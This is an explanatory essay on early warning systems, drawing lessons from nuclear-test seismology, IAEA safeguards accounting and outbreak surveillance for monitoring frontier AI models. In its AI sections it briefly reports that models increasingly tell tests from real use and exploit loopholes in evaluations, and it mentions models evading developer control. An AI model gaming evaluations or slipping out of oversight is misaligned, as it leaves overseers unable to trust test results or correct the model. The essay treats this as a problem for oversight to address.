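# Early warning systems for catastrophic technology risks: what nuclear and pandemic monitoring can teach AI policy

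## What an early warning system is

An early warning system is a set of people, instruments and rules for observing a danger, interpreting the observations, warning those who can act, and preparing them to act in time. Governments run such systems for floods, cyclones, missile attacks, secret nuclear tests and disease outbreaks. Some have begun to build similar systems for the most advanced AI models, which may have abilities that could lead to mass harm.

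*Early warning system*, the standard definition in disaster policy from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements, which can be illustrated with a river that floods. Knowledge of the risk comes from collecting data and assessing which towns could flood, how deep and how often. Monitoring includes detection, analysis and forecasting, which here require gauges and someone who can use upstream readings to predict the water level downstream. Communication means that an official source issues a warning people can act on, with the likelihood and expected impact. Capacity to respond must exist before the warning arrives, and includes shelters, evacuation routes and a mayor who knows she has the authority to order an evacuation.

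UNDRR adds that a failure in one element, or poor coordination between them, can bring down the whole system. This is because the elements work in series. A good forecast that stays in the forecaster's office saves nobody, and neither does a warning that reaches a town with no road out. Suppose that each element works nine times out of ten, independently of the others. All four then work together in $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ of cases, so the system fails in about one flood out of three. Now suppose that three elements work perfectly and the town manages to evacuate only half the time. The system succeeds half the time, and better gauges will not change that. (Real failures are rarely independent, since the storm that floods the town may also cut its telephone lines, so the multiplication is only a rough guide.)

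There is some evidence that complete systems save lives. Death rates from disasters are nearly six times lower in countries with more comprehensive warning systems than in countries with limited ones, according to UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025). Warnings probably explain only part of that gap, because countries with better warning systems also tend to have more advanced plans for reducing disaster risk, and many of them are presumably richer. Coverage is also uneven. 119 countries (60%) report having a system for several hazards, but only 43% of small island developing states do, according to the World Meteorological Organization's summary of the same report, also titled *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025). These figures don't show whether all four elements work in the countries that report having a system.

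### The lead-time condition

A warning is useful only if there is still time to prevent the harm. With the clock starting when the danger does, the condition is:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

Here $T$ is the time until the harm can no longer be prevented. If the warning goes out on confirmation, the lead time is the time left at that point, $T - t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{confirm}}$. Deciding and acting both have to fit within it.

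In a hypothetical outbreak, a new respiratory infection starts with one person in a city, and the total number of people infected doubles every four days. The health department can contain the disease by tracing and isolating contacts until about 1,000 people have been infected, after which its staff cannot keep up. The total reaches 1,024 after ten doublings, so the department has 40 days from the first infection. Hospitals notice unusual cases on day 24, when 64 people have been infected. A laboratory takes five days to confirm that the patients share a new disease, so the warning goes out on day 29, with a lead time of 11 days. Officials then take four days to choose a response. The department takes five more to deploy its contact tracers, who are ready on day 38, two days before the deadline.

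| Days needed for each step | Detect | Confirm | Decide | Act | Total | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 24 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 38 | 40 |
| Officials take a week to decide | 24 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 41 | 40 |
| Infections double every three days | 18 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 30 |
| Same, but hospitals notice at 16 infections | 12 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 26 | 30 |

Three extra days of deliberation are enough to lose the city. The city is also lost if the disease spreads faster, because laboratories and committees still work at the same speed. Faster spread brings detection forward by six days but cuts the time available by ten. Earlier detection can make up the loss, as the last row shows, and so could a faster laboratory or a response that officials had agreed on in advance.

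Real outbreaks involve more than four steps. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, is guidance from a working group of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It lists ten milestones between exposure to a disease and the start of a public health intervention, eight of which come before anyone decides to investigate. People have to fall ill and then do something that leaves a record, such as buying medicine or visiting a clinic. The clinic has to enter the visit in a database, process the data and pass them on, and software has to sort the records and flag a pattern. A delay at any of these points reduces lead time, just as a committee's slow decision does.

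Intelligence agencies set much the same condition. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, reviewed some sixty years of definitions for the US National Intelligence University and found that they repeatedly require warning to be timely. He quotes John Bird, a former national intelligence officer for warning, as saying that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." Warning too early can also fail, because the options for responding may not exist yet and because people stop listening after too many false alarms. Proctor therefore objects to writing fixed time periods into the definition. What counts as timely depends at least on how fast the threat might develop and when the people responding to it can make their decisions. A warning about an emerging technology may have to arrive years ahead, in time for budget decisions.

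He also treats a warning as a message to a particular recipient. Collecting and analysing evidence is not a warning until someone explicitly tells a decision-maker who has the power to act, and the message has to be convincing enough to prompt a decision.

### Signals, thresholds and errors

A *signal* is an observable trace that a danger may be present, such as a seismic wave, a cluster of deaths or a test score. The *detection threshold* is the smallest event that a system can reliably pick up, and it depends largely on equipment and data. In the invented city, it was 64 infections. The *alarm threshold* is the level of evidence, chosen by people, at which someone must be warned or must act. The city waited for laboratory confirmation. It could have gained five days by raising the alarm at the first odd cluster, on day 24, but it would then sometimes have mobilised against ordinary influenza.

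A *false alarm* is a warning when the danger is absent, and a *miss* is a danger that drew no warning. With the same data and methods, a lower alarm threshold generally means fewer misses and more false alarms. The *base rate* is how often the danger occurs, regardless of any signal. When the base rate is very low, most alarms may be false even if the detector is good.

A low base rate also affects how useful the absence of an alarm is. Buehler and colleagues point out that if terrorist attacks with a disease are rare, the main purpose of watching for them may be reassurance. That reassurance is credible only if the system has been shown to detect outbreaks of the kind and size that officials are ruling out. Similarly, a test that finds nothing alarming in an AI model is credible reassurance only if it has been shown to detect the kind and degree of danger being ruled out.

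### The dangers to be compared

Nuclear monitoring covers several dangers. One is secret testing. States carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The treaty is still not in force, but a worldwide network of stations already monitors for explosions. Another danger is diversion, in which a state takes uranium or plutonium from a civilian programme for use in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks for this through measures known as safeguards. A missile attack leaves the least time to respond. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so a state has only minutes to detect it, confirm the attack, decide what to do and act.

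A pandemic starts with a handful of infections and, if nobody contains it, spreads across the world. COVID-19 spread this way and killed millions of people. The early cases can look like ordinary illness, which makes them hard for a warning system to detect. Health departments look for a rise in disease above its usual level, but such a rise has many possible causes, and Buehler and colleagues regard a statistical deviation as grounds for investigating but not enough by itself to define an outbreak. Confirming an outbreak is a judgement that depends on how severe and contagious the disease is, how confident doctors are in the diagnosis, and even whether there are good options for controlling it. In the first days, officials may not know whether the origin is natural, accidental or deliberate.

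The AI danger comes mainly from frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. These general-purpose systems can write software, work through scientific problems and operate other programs as agents. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted only seven companies with a frontier model in May 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. The category changes as the technology advances, and the models on his list have since had successors.

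Lawmakers need a firmer cutoff, and most have based it on compute, the computing power used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws. Both use California's threshold. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, but the developer can contest this.

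Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that these numbers have no strong technical basis. She cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover many that are far from the frontier. It can also miss dangerous models, since developers can distil a large model into a small one that keeps much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore defines the frontier by capability alone, with no fixed figure, and includes agents and other systems that developers build on top of the models. This seems closer to what a warning system should track. The practical drawback is that somebody has to test a finished model to learn what it can do, whereas a developer can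 estimate compute before training starts.

A severe capability is an ability of an AI model that could lead to mass harm. California's law, for example, covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, such as the contents of a textbook.

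*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a longer list of abilities to test for, which adds psychological manipulation, deception and skill at AI research itself. Models already have some of these abilities. The *Consensus* cites a finding that frontier models surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, and describes models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Such results come from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and the *Consensus* says the science behind them is not fully mature. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, the European Commission gave contracts in late 2025 to the research organisations METR and Epoch AI and the testing company EquiStamp to help its officials spot signs that models are slipping out of human control.

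### Events and unused abilities

Missile warning and outbreak surveillance detect events that have already begun, such as a missile launch or the spread of a disease, so that people can limit the harm that follows. An evaluation of an AI model tests for an ability that people may not have used yet. Nuclear safeguards are similar, because diverted plutonium has harmed no one until a state builds a bomb and sets it off.

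Cold War intelligence agencies made a related distinction. "Strategic" warning came before an attack, ideally while the enemy was still preparing, and "tactical" warning came once hostilities had started. Proctor argues against treating these as fixed categories, because agencies can use them to claim authority or avoid inconvenient work, and because they leave a gap where a long-term concern turns into a crisis. His objection is strongest against dividing warnings by timescale or by the rank of the recipient. Dividing them by what the observer is looking at seems more defensible, because the evidence is different, but it could still leave a gap. California's law has provisions on both sides of that division. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they release a model, and must report critical incidents, such as a loss of control that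 causes injury or death.

Warning of an ability is attractive because it can come much earlier than warning of an event. But $T$ becomes very hard to estimate, since it depends on when, if ever, somebody uses the ability. The warning is also harder to confirm. A growing outbreak produces more evidence every day, while an unused ability may produce no further evidence until the harm occurs. If officials act and nothing happens, they may never learn whether the warning was right.

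AI companies have already had to make decisions of this kind. In 2025, several released new models with additional protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This is a low alarm threshold, since failing to rule out the danger was enough to trigger action. The report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

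Misses are also harder to discover with AI. Doctors will eventually notice an undetected outbreak as hospitals fill, but a severe capability that testers overlook can remain in a model in everyday use without any visible sign. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become a more realistic worry because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

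## Detecting nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System, a network that monitors for nuclear tests. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. The plan for the network calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples, or 337 facilities in total. By February 2026, the CTBTO had certified that the equipment and data at 307 of them met its standards (CTBTO, 2026).

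An explosion leaves different traces in rock, water and air, so the stations use several technologies. The planned numbers in the table come from the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical study of how well the ban can be monitored. The last column gives the average share of data that certified stations delivered, as reported in the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

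| Stations | Planned | What they record | Data available, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Ground motion, sent continuously | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Ground motion, for a closer look at events already detected | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean | 85% |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 98% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles at all 80, radioactive xenon gas at 40 | 96% (particles), 87% (gas) |

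Sound carries so far through the ocean that 11 hydroacoustic stations can cover it. The National Research Council cites an earlier estimate that the network would detect an underwater nuclear explosion as small as one tonne of TNT. Analysts could recognise an atmospheric test as nuclear if its yield were at least about 500 to 1,000 tonnes. Underground tests are the hardest case because the rock can trap the radioactive debris. Every known test since 1980 has taken place underground, so monitoring relies mainly on seismic stations.

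### Following a signal

Suppose somebody sets off an underground explosion 720 km from a seismic station. The fastest waves are P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. They move at about 8 km per second and arrive after 90 seconds. S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side, travel at about 60% of that speed and arrive a minute later. The gap between them grows with distance, so analysts can use it to estimate how far away the source is.

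The ground is never completely still, so software has to distinguish the arrival of a seismic wave from background noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard method. The software compares the average amplitude in a short window with the average in a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a set value. Many primary stations are arrays of sensors spread over several kilometres. Adding their recordings together improves the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly the square root of the number of sensors. An array of 16 can therefore detect a signal about a quarter the size of the smallest that a single sensor can detect, or slightly larger in practice. The order in which a wave reaches the sensors also shows which direction it came from.

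A closed communications network carries the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. A good station may register hundreds of signals a day, many of them from small events nearby. The centre has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Its software searches for a place, a time and a magnitude that would account for a set of signals, and produces a list of possible events after three automatic stages. Analysts then review the list. Kitov estimates that about 60% of the events in the centre's final bulletin start from this list. Analysts find the rest in other ways, including searching the recordings from scratch.

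The bulletin merges seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound detections. Radionuclide results come later, because the wind has to carry the material to a station. The centre uses weather data to model the path the air took to the station, which can link a radioactive sample to a seismic event several days earlier.

The treaty leaves it to member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The centre screens out events that clearly look like earthquakes and offers technical advice.

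### Telling explosions from earthquakes

About 21 seismic events above magnitude 4 occur worldwide each day, according to the National Research Council, and the number grows about tenfold for each unit of magnitude below that. Analysts can screen out some of these events by their location. An event more than 10 km deep is unlikely to be an explosion, because nobody buries a bomb that deep.

For the remaining seismic events, analysts compare the strengths of different types of waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves (P-waves). In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves (S-waves) and strong waves along the Earth's surface. A high ratio of P-waves to S-waves therefore suggests an explosion.

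For larger events, analysts can tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along its surface. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) did this for the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, using an array in Norway. An earthquake and a large explosion in May 1992 had similar body-wave magnitudes but very different surface waves. The researchers could also identify a Chinese test in October 1993, even though its surface waves barely registered, because an earthquake of that magnitude would have produced surface waves well above the noise. However, one earthquake's aftershock was too small for its surface waves to show up at the array, so analysts could not use their absence to distinguish it from an explosion.

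For small events, analysts need to make the P-to-S comparison at high frequencies, which works best within about 1,600 km of the event. S-waves die out faster than P-waves in some regions, such as parts of the Middle East, so an earthquake there can look more like an explosion. Analysts correct for this by studying many known earthquakes in the same region.

Mine blasts complicate the detection of nuclear tests less than researchers feared in the early 1990s. The mining industry uses millions of tonnes of explosives a year, but almost all large blasts consist of many small charges fired in sequence, often over tens of seconds. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) found that such blasts typically register 1.5 to 2 magnitude units lower than a single well-placed charge of the same total size. Distant stations do not detect most of them.

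### Why xenon matters

Seismic waves can show that an explosion occurred, but not that it was nuclear. Khalturin and colleagues found no systematic difference between chemical and nuclear explosions in how efficiently they can generate seismic waves.

Radioactive xenon can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. Splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei produces radioactive forms of xenon, which no chemical explosive can produce. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out through cracks in rock even when the rock traps most other debris. The forms that monitoring stations look for have half-lives of about nine hours to 12 days, so a detection points to recent fission rather than a test from decades ago.

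Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts have to compare the proportions of its isotopes and check whether the wind could have carried the gas from the suspected site. Finding no xenon is weaker evidence than finding it, because the gas may have stayed underground or missed the stations. Coverage was also incomplete as of June 2025, when the CTBTO had certified only 26 of the planned 40 xenon systems.

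### From magnitude to yield

Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic measure of wave size, so waves are ten times larger at magnitude 5 than at magnitude 4. For well-confined explosions at Lop Nor, the National Research Council uses

$$m_b = 4.45 + 0.75\,\log_{10} Y$$

where $m_b$ is the magnitude measured from P-waves and $Y$ is the yield in kilotonnes of TNT. Khalturin and colleagues give the same constants for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the rock also transmits waves well. One kilotonne produces a magnitude of 4.45, and ten kilotonnes produce 5.2.

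Both constants depend on the test conditions. The rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the seismic waves, so the first constant there is 4.05, and an explosion must be three to four times as large to reach the same magnitude. The second constant is 0.75 because states generally buried larger devices deeper to contain the explosions. At a constant depth, magnitude would rise by a full unit for each tenfold increase in yield.

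### North Korea's six tests

The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. Their magnitudes ranged from about 4.1 for the first to about 6.1 for the last, which correspond to yields of roughly 340 tonnes and 160 kilotonnes under the formula. According to Rudaw, CTBTO head Robert Floyd has pointed out that the detections include the smallest test, in 2006. The network was still far from complete at the time.

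Xenon detection has been less consistent. A station at Yellowknife in Canada picked up traces about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, but the stations found none after the larger test of 2009. In 2013 a station in Japan detected xenon 55 days after the explosion. The seismic evidence for an explosion was strong each time, but confirming that it was nuclear depended on whether xenon leaked out and the wind carried it to a station.

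North Korea's nuclear tests also set off earthquakes, which let seismologists check whether they could tell the two apart. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) compares the six explosions with six aftershocks of the last two tests. Routine processing had detected only two of those aftershocks, and software found the other four by searching for waveforms similar to those of earlier events. Based on P-to-S ratios at an array in South Korea, the probability that any given aftershock did not belong with the explosions was above 99.996%. The separation was even clearer at another array.

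With only 12 events, the exact percentage depends heavily on the statistical model. The events also all came from one small area that nearby stations recorded well. Even so, the gap between the two groups was very large. The distinction still matters because nearly 1,400 triggered earthquakes have occurred since the last test, according to *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* (Starr, 2026).

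### The 500-tonne threshold

The CTBTO says that its network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test if the yield is at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The network can sometimes detect smaller explosions, such as the 2006 North Korean test, which was probably below this threshold. The threshold is a general figure, and the network performs much better in some places than in others.

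Distance accounts for much of the difference in detection thresholds. The National Research Council puts the threshold for stations thousands of kilometres away at about magnitude 3.8, or 200 tonnes in rock that transmits waves well. With the magnitude-to-yield constants for Nevada, the same magnitude would mean nearly 500 tonnes, which may be one reason the CTBTO quotes a higher figure. For stations within 1,600 km, in areas that the United States watches closely, the threshold falls to about magnitude 2.8, or 20 tonnes. Instruments at the test site itself could lower it to about 5 tonnes, but the host country would have to agree to them.

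Nearby stations are better at picking out small explosions and comparing their P-waves with their S-waves. High frequencies are especially useful for both tasks, and seismic waves lose them over long distances. But waves between nearby points travel through the Earth's crust and upper mantle, where the rock varies a lot and distorts them. Seismologists need records of past events in the same area to correct for this distortion.

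Known test sites have records of past explosions. Lindholm et al. (2002) selected 23 stations and arrays to monitor Lop Nor, steered the arrays towards the site, and calibrated them with past Chinese tests. This gave a continuous estimate of the largest event that could have gone undetected there. Another method searches new recordings for matches to the waveform of an earlier event, which can reveal signals too weak for the standard detector. Kitov estimates that such matching can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten.

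### Muffling an explosion

A state that wants to hide a test can set off the device in a large underground cavity. If the cavity is big enough, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure inside it, and the surrounding rock springs back instead of melting or cracking. Seismologists call this decoupling. The decoupling factor is how many times smaller it makes the seismic waves.

There is very little evidence on how well decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic waves, works. The best comes from Sterling, a 380-tonne US test in 1966. It used a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt dome, which reduced the waves by a factor of about 70. In 1976 the Soviet Union tried an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotonnes at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. That cavity was too small for full decoupling, and the National Research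 Council puts the reduction at only a factor of 12 to 15.

The National Research Council reports that many seismic stations, some as far away as Canada, recorded the Azgir explosion at magnitude 4.06. Kitov, however, says the explosion was successfully hidden from observers outside the Soviet Union. The Council's account is more convincing because it gives a specific magnitude from distant stations.

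No state is known to have carried out a fully decoupled nuclear test in hard rock. Decoupled chemical explosions in hard rock, none larger than about ten tonnes, reduced the seismic signal by factors of 20 to 40. The National Research Council argues that a cautious cheater would count on a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and would not attempt a test above 500 tonnes. Hard rock also contains cracks that can let xenon escape. Escape is more likely after a decoupled explosion, because it does not melt the surrounding rock and seal the cracks.

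Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. The National Research Council calculated that, for a one-kilotonne explosion, the factor by which decoupling weakens the seismic signal falls from about 70 at low frequencies to 30 at 15 cycles per second and 10 at 25. Stations near the Chinese test site often record waves of up to 20 cycles per second, so a muffled explosion could be easier to detect there than the low-frequency factor suggests.

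### Lop Nor, 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had used decoupling to conceal its testing and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. Five days later, the Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

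On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nor, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT. He said the data did not fit a mining blast and were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. The station, at Makanchi, belongs to the CTBTO's network.

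Once it had a specific time to check, the CTBTO confirmed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Floyd said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that "with this data alone" nobody could determine their cause with confidence. This is compatible with the first statement, which said only that no event looked like a nuclear test.

The routine bulletin had not included either of them. Kitov, who did not know the time of the alleged test, reprocessed three days of data from the area around Lop Nor. The bulletin listed one event there in that period, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 on 22 June, 80 minutes after the time Yeaw gave and at a different place. Waveform matching produced 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, but analysts had not yet checked them. Most fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industry. Kitov found that the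 bulletin misses many events in this region below about magnitude 4, so the absence of an entry at magnitude 2.75 is only weak evidence that no such event occurred.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, independently found a small signal at 09:18. Its P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR said that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the evidence comes from a single good station, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. This seems a fair reading, because seismologists had only one weak signal, whereas in North Korea they had clear recordings at several stations and six known explosions to compare with the aftershocks.

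#### How large could the explosion have been?

Putting magnitude 2.75 into the formula gives

$$\log_{10} Y = \frac{2.75 - 4.45}{0.75} \approx -2.27, \qquad Y \approx 0.0054 \text{ kilotonnes}$$

or about 5 tonnes of TNT. This pushes the formula far below the range for which seismologists calibrated it. Waldhauser et al. give yields of about 1 to 650 kilotonnes for the known underground tests at Lop Nor, with magnitudes of about 4.5 to 6.5. The waves from the 2020 event were more than 50 times smaller than those from the weakest of these tests.

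The National Research Council replaces 0.75 with 1.0 for events below magnitude 4, since nobody is likely to bury such a small device as deep as the original formula implies. With the other constant unchanged, the yield is about 20 tonnes. A few chemical explosions offer a rough check. Khalturin and colleagues list two 9-tonne shots in Kazakhstan in 1987 that registered about magnitude 3.1. The original formula predicts 2.9 for that size and the modified one 2.4, so these shots support the lower yield given by the original formula. But a 20-tonne shot that blew out at the surface registered only 2.7. A yield between 5 and 20 tonnes seems reasonable for an explosion without a cavity, though this range excludes any error in the magnitude itself.

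If there was a cavity, the yield has to be multiplied by the decoupling factor:

| Assumed setting | Starting from 5.4 tonnes | Starting from 20 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | 5 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock, factor 20 | 110 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock, factor 40 | 220 tonnes | 800 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt, factor 70 | 380 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes |

The right-hand column is probably the better guide to a muffled explosion. Decoupling factors measure how much the waves shrink, so multiplying the yield by the same number is strictly correct only if magnitude rises by a full unit for each tenfold increase in yield. Ben Dando of NORSAR gave NPR similar figures, saying that the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons without a cavity, and to hundreds of tons or even a kilotonne with one (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese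 nuclear test*).

The salt figures probably do not apply to Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez say in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the geology suits decoupling because the site lies in a salt lake. But a decoupling cavity in salt needs a thick deposit deep underground, and the National Research Council found no significant thickness of salt at the test site. China's earlier underground tests there were in granite and other rock. A test in 2020 would therefore more likely have yielded a few hundred tonnes, or less if the cavity was imperfect.

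A fully decoupled explosion of 400 tonnes would need a cavity about 18 metres in radius, scaled down from the National Research Council's figure of 25 metres for one kilotonne. Workers would have to dig out about 26,000 cubic metres of solid rock and dispose of it without attracting attention. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is only weak evidence against a test, because the digging could have finished before March or taken place elsewhere on the very large site.

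#### What else could explain the signal

These yields apply only if the event was an explosion, and the larger ones only if China also hid it in a cavity. A small earthquake could have produced the same signal, and so could a chemical explosion of only a few tonnes, according to Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026).

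The second event, 12 seconds after the first, does not settle the question either. An underground explosion can leave a cavity that collapses soon afterwards, but earthquakes can also come in pairs. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 59 km apart. That distance would rule out a collapse, because it would have to happen where the explosion did. But such faint signals are hard to locate, and the two events may have been much closer together. Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion".

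The open evidence neither shows that China carried out a nuclear test nor rules one out. Other intelligence might explain Yeaw's confidence, but he declined to say whether the United States had any. Xenon from a June 2020 test would have decayed long ago, but any radioactive samples that US aircraft collected at the time could be decisive. Recordings from closer seismic stations would also help. China has a large network of seismometers, but outsiders have little access to the data. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, has suggested encouraging China to share the relevant recordings.

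If the treaty were in force, member states could also send inspectors to look for underground cavities and damaged rock. They would need a fairly precise location, because the treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 km in radius. The CTBTO's two estimated locations are too far apart to fit inside one such circle.

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site to improve detection of decoupled explosions. The explosion included radioactive tracers, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026), presumably so that researchers could follow how gas escapes through the rock. The researchers will use the data to check their models and refine their detection software. Chemical explosives have a much lower energy density than nuclear devices,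 so converting the results into a decoupling factor for a nuclear test will still involve some guesswork.

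## Keeping account of nuclear material and of AI computing power

A seismic network can only warn of a nuclear device that already exists. To learn of a weapons programme sooner, inspectors count the material that a bomb needs. Monitoring centres on plutonium and enriched uranium because a state can assemble a weapon unnoticed in a small laboratory, but making the material usually takes a large plant or releases traces that outsiders can detect (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*).

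Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the inspectors check those accounts.

### How much, and how soon

The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

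| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

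The detection goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The agency can allow more time for detection in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

The conversion times roughly estimate $T$ in the lead-time condition. They are pessimistic because the agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops and made and tested every other part of the bomb. They also exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. Even so, the detection goals are not strict. A well-prepared state could turn stolen plutonium metal into components in ten days, while inspectors who met their goal might take a month to notice. For the other materials, the goal is equal to or slightly longer than the longest estimated conversion time. Safeguards may therefore give no lead time against a state as prepared as the agency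 assumes. They may still deter a state that cannot be sure of finishing before inspectors find out, although the agency concedes that nobody can really measure this effect.

### Balancing the books

Inspectors look for missing material with the same arithmetic that a shop uses to find missing stock:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

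MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Receipts include anything the plant produces, and shipments include waste and other recorded losses. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg, ships 7,400 kg and measures 590 kg at the end. The MUF is 10 kg, slightly more than a significant quantity.

The significance of material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the plant. A power station holds its uranium in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, so the MUF should be zero and any other result calls for an investigation. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium and has to measure it in tanks, pipes, powders and waste, so its MUF is never exactly zero.

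*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) recounts a calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Miller's figures imply that about 7,480 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant annually. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the expected standard error of a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance as 1% of throughput. For Rokkasho, that is about 75 kg, or more than nine significant quantities.

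If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years, they have to set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or 123 kg. For a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard errors higher:

$$3.29 \times 0.01 \times 7{,}480 \approx 246 \text{ kg}$$

That is enough plutonium for about 30 bombs. The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for smaller losses:

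| Plutonium diverted in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 28% |
| 123 kg | 15 | 50% |
| 246 kg | 31 | 95% |

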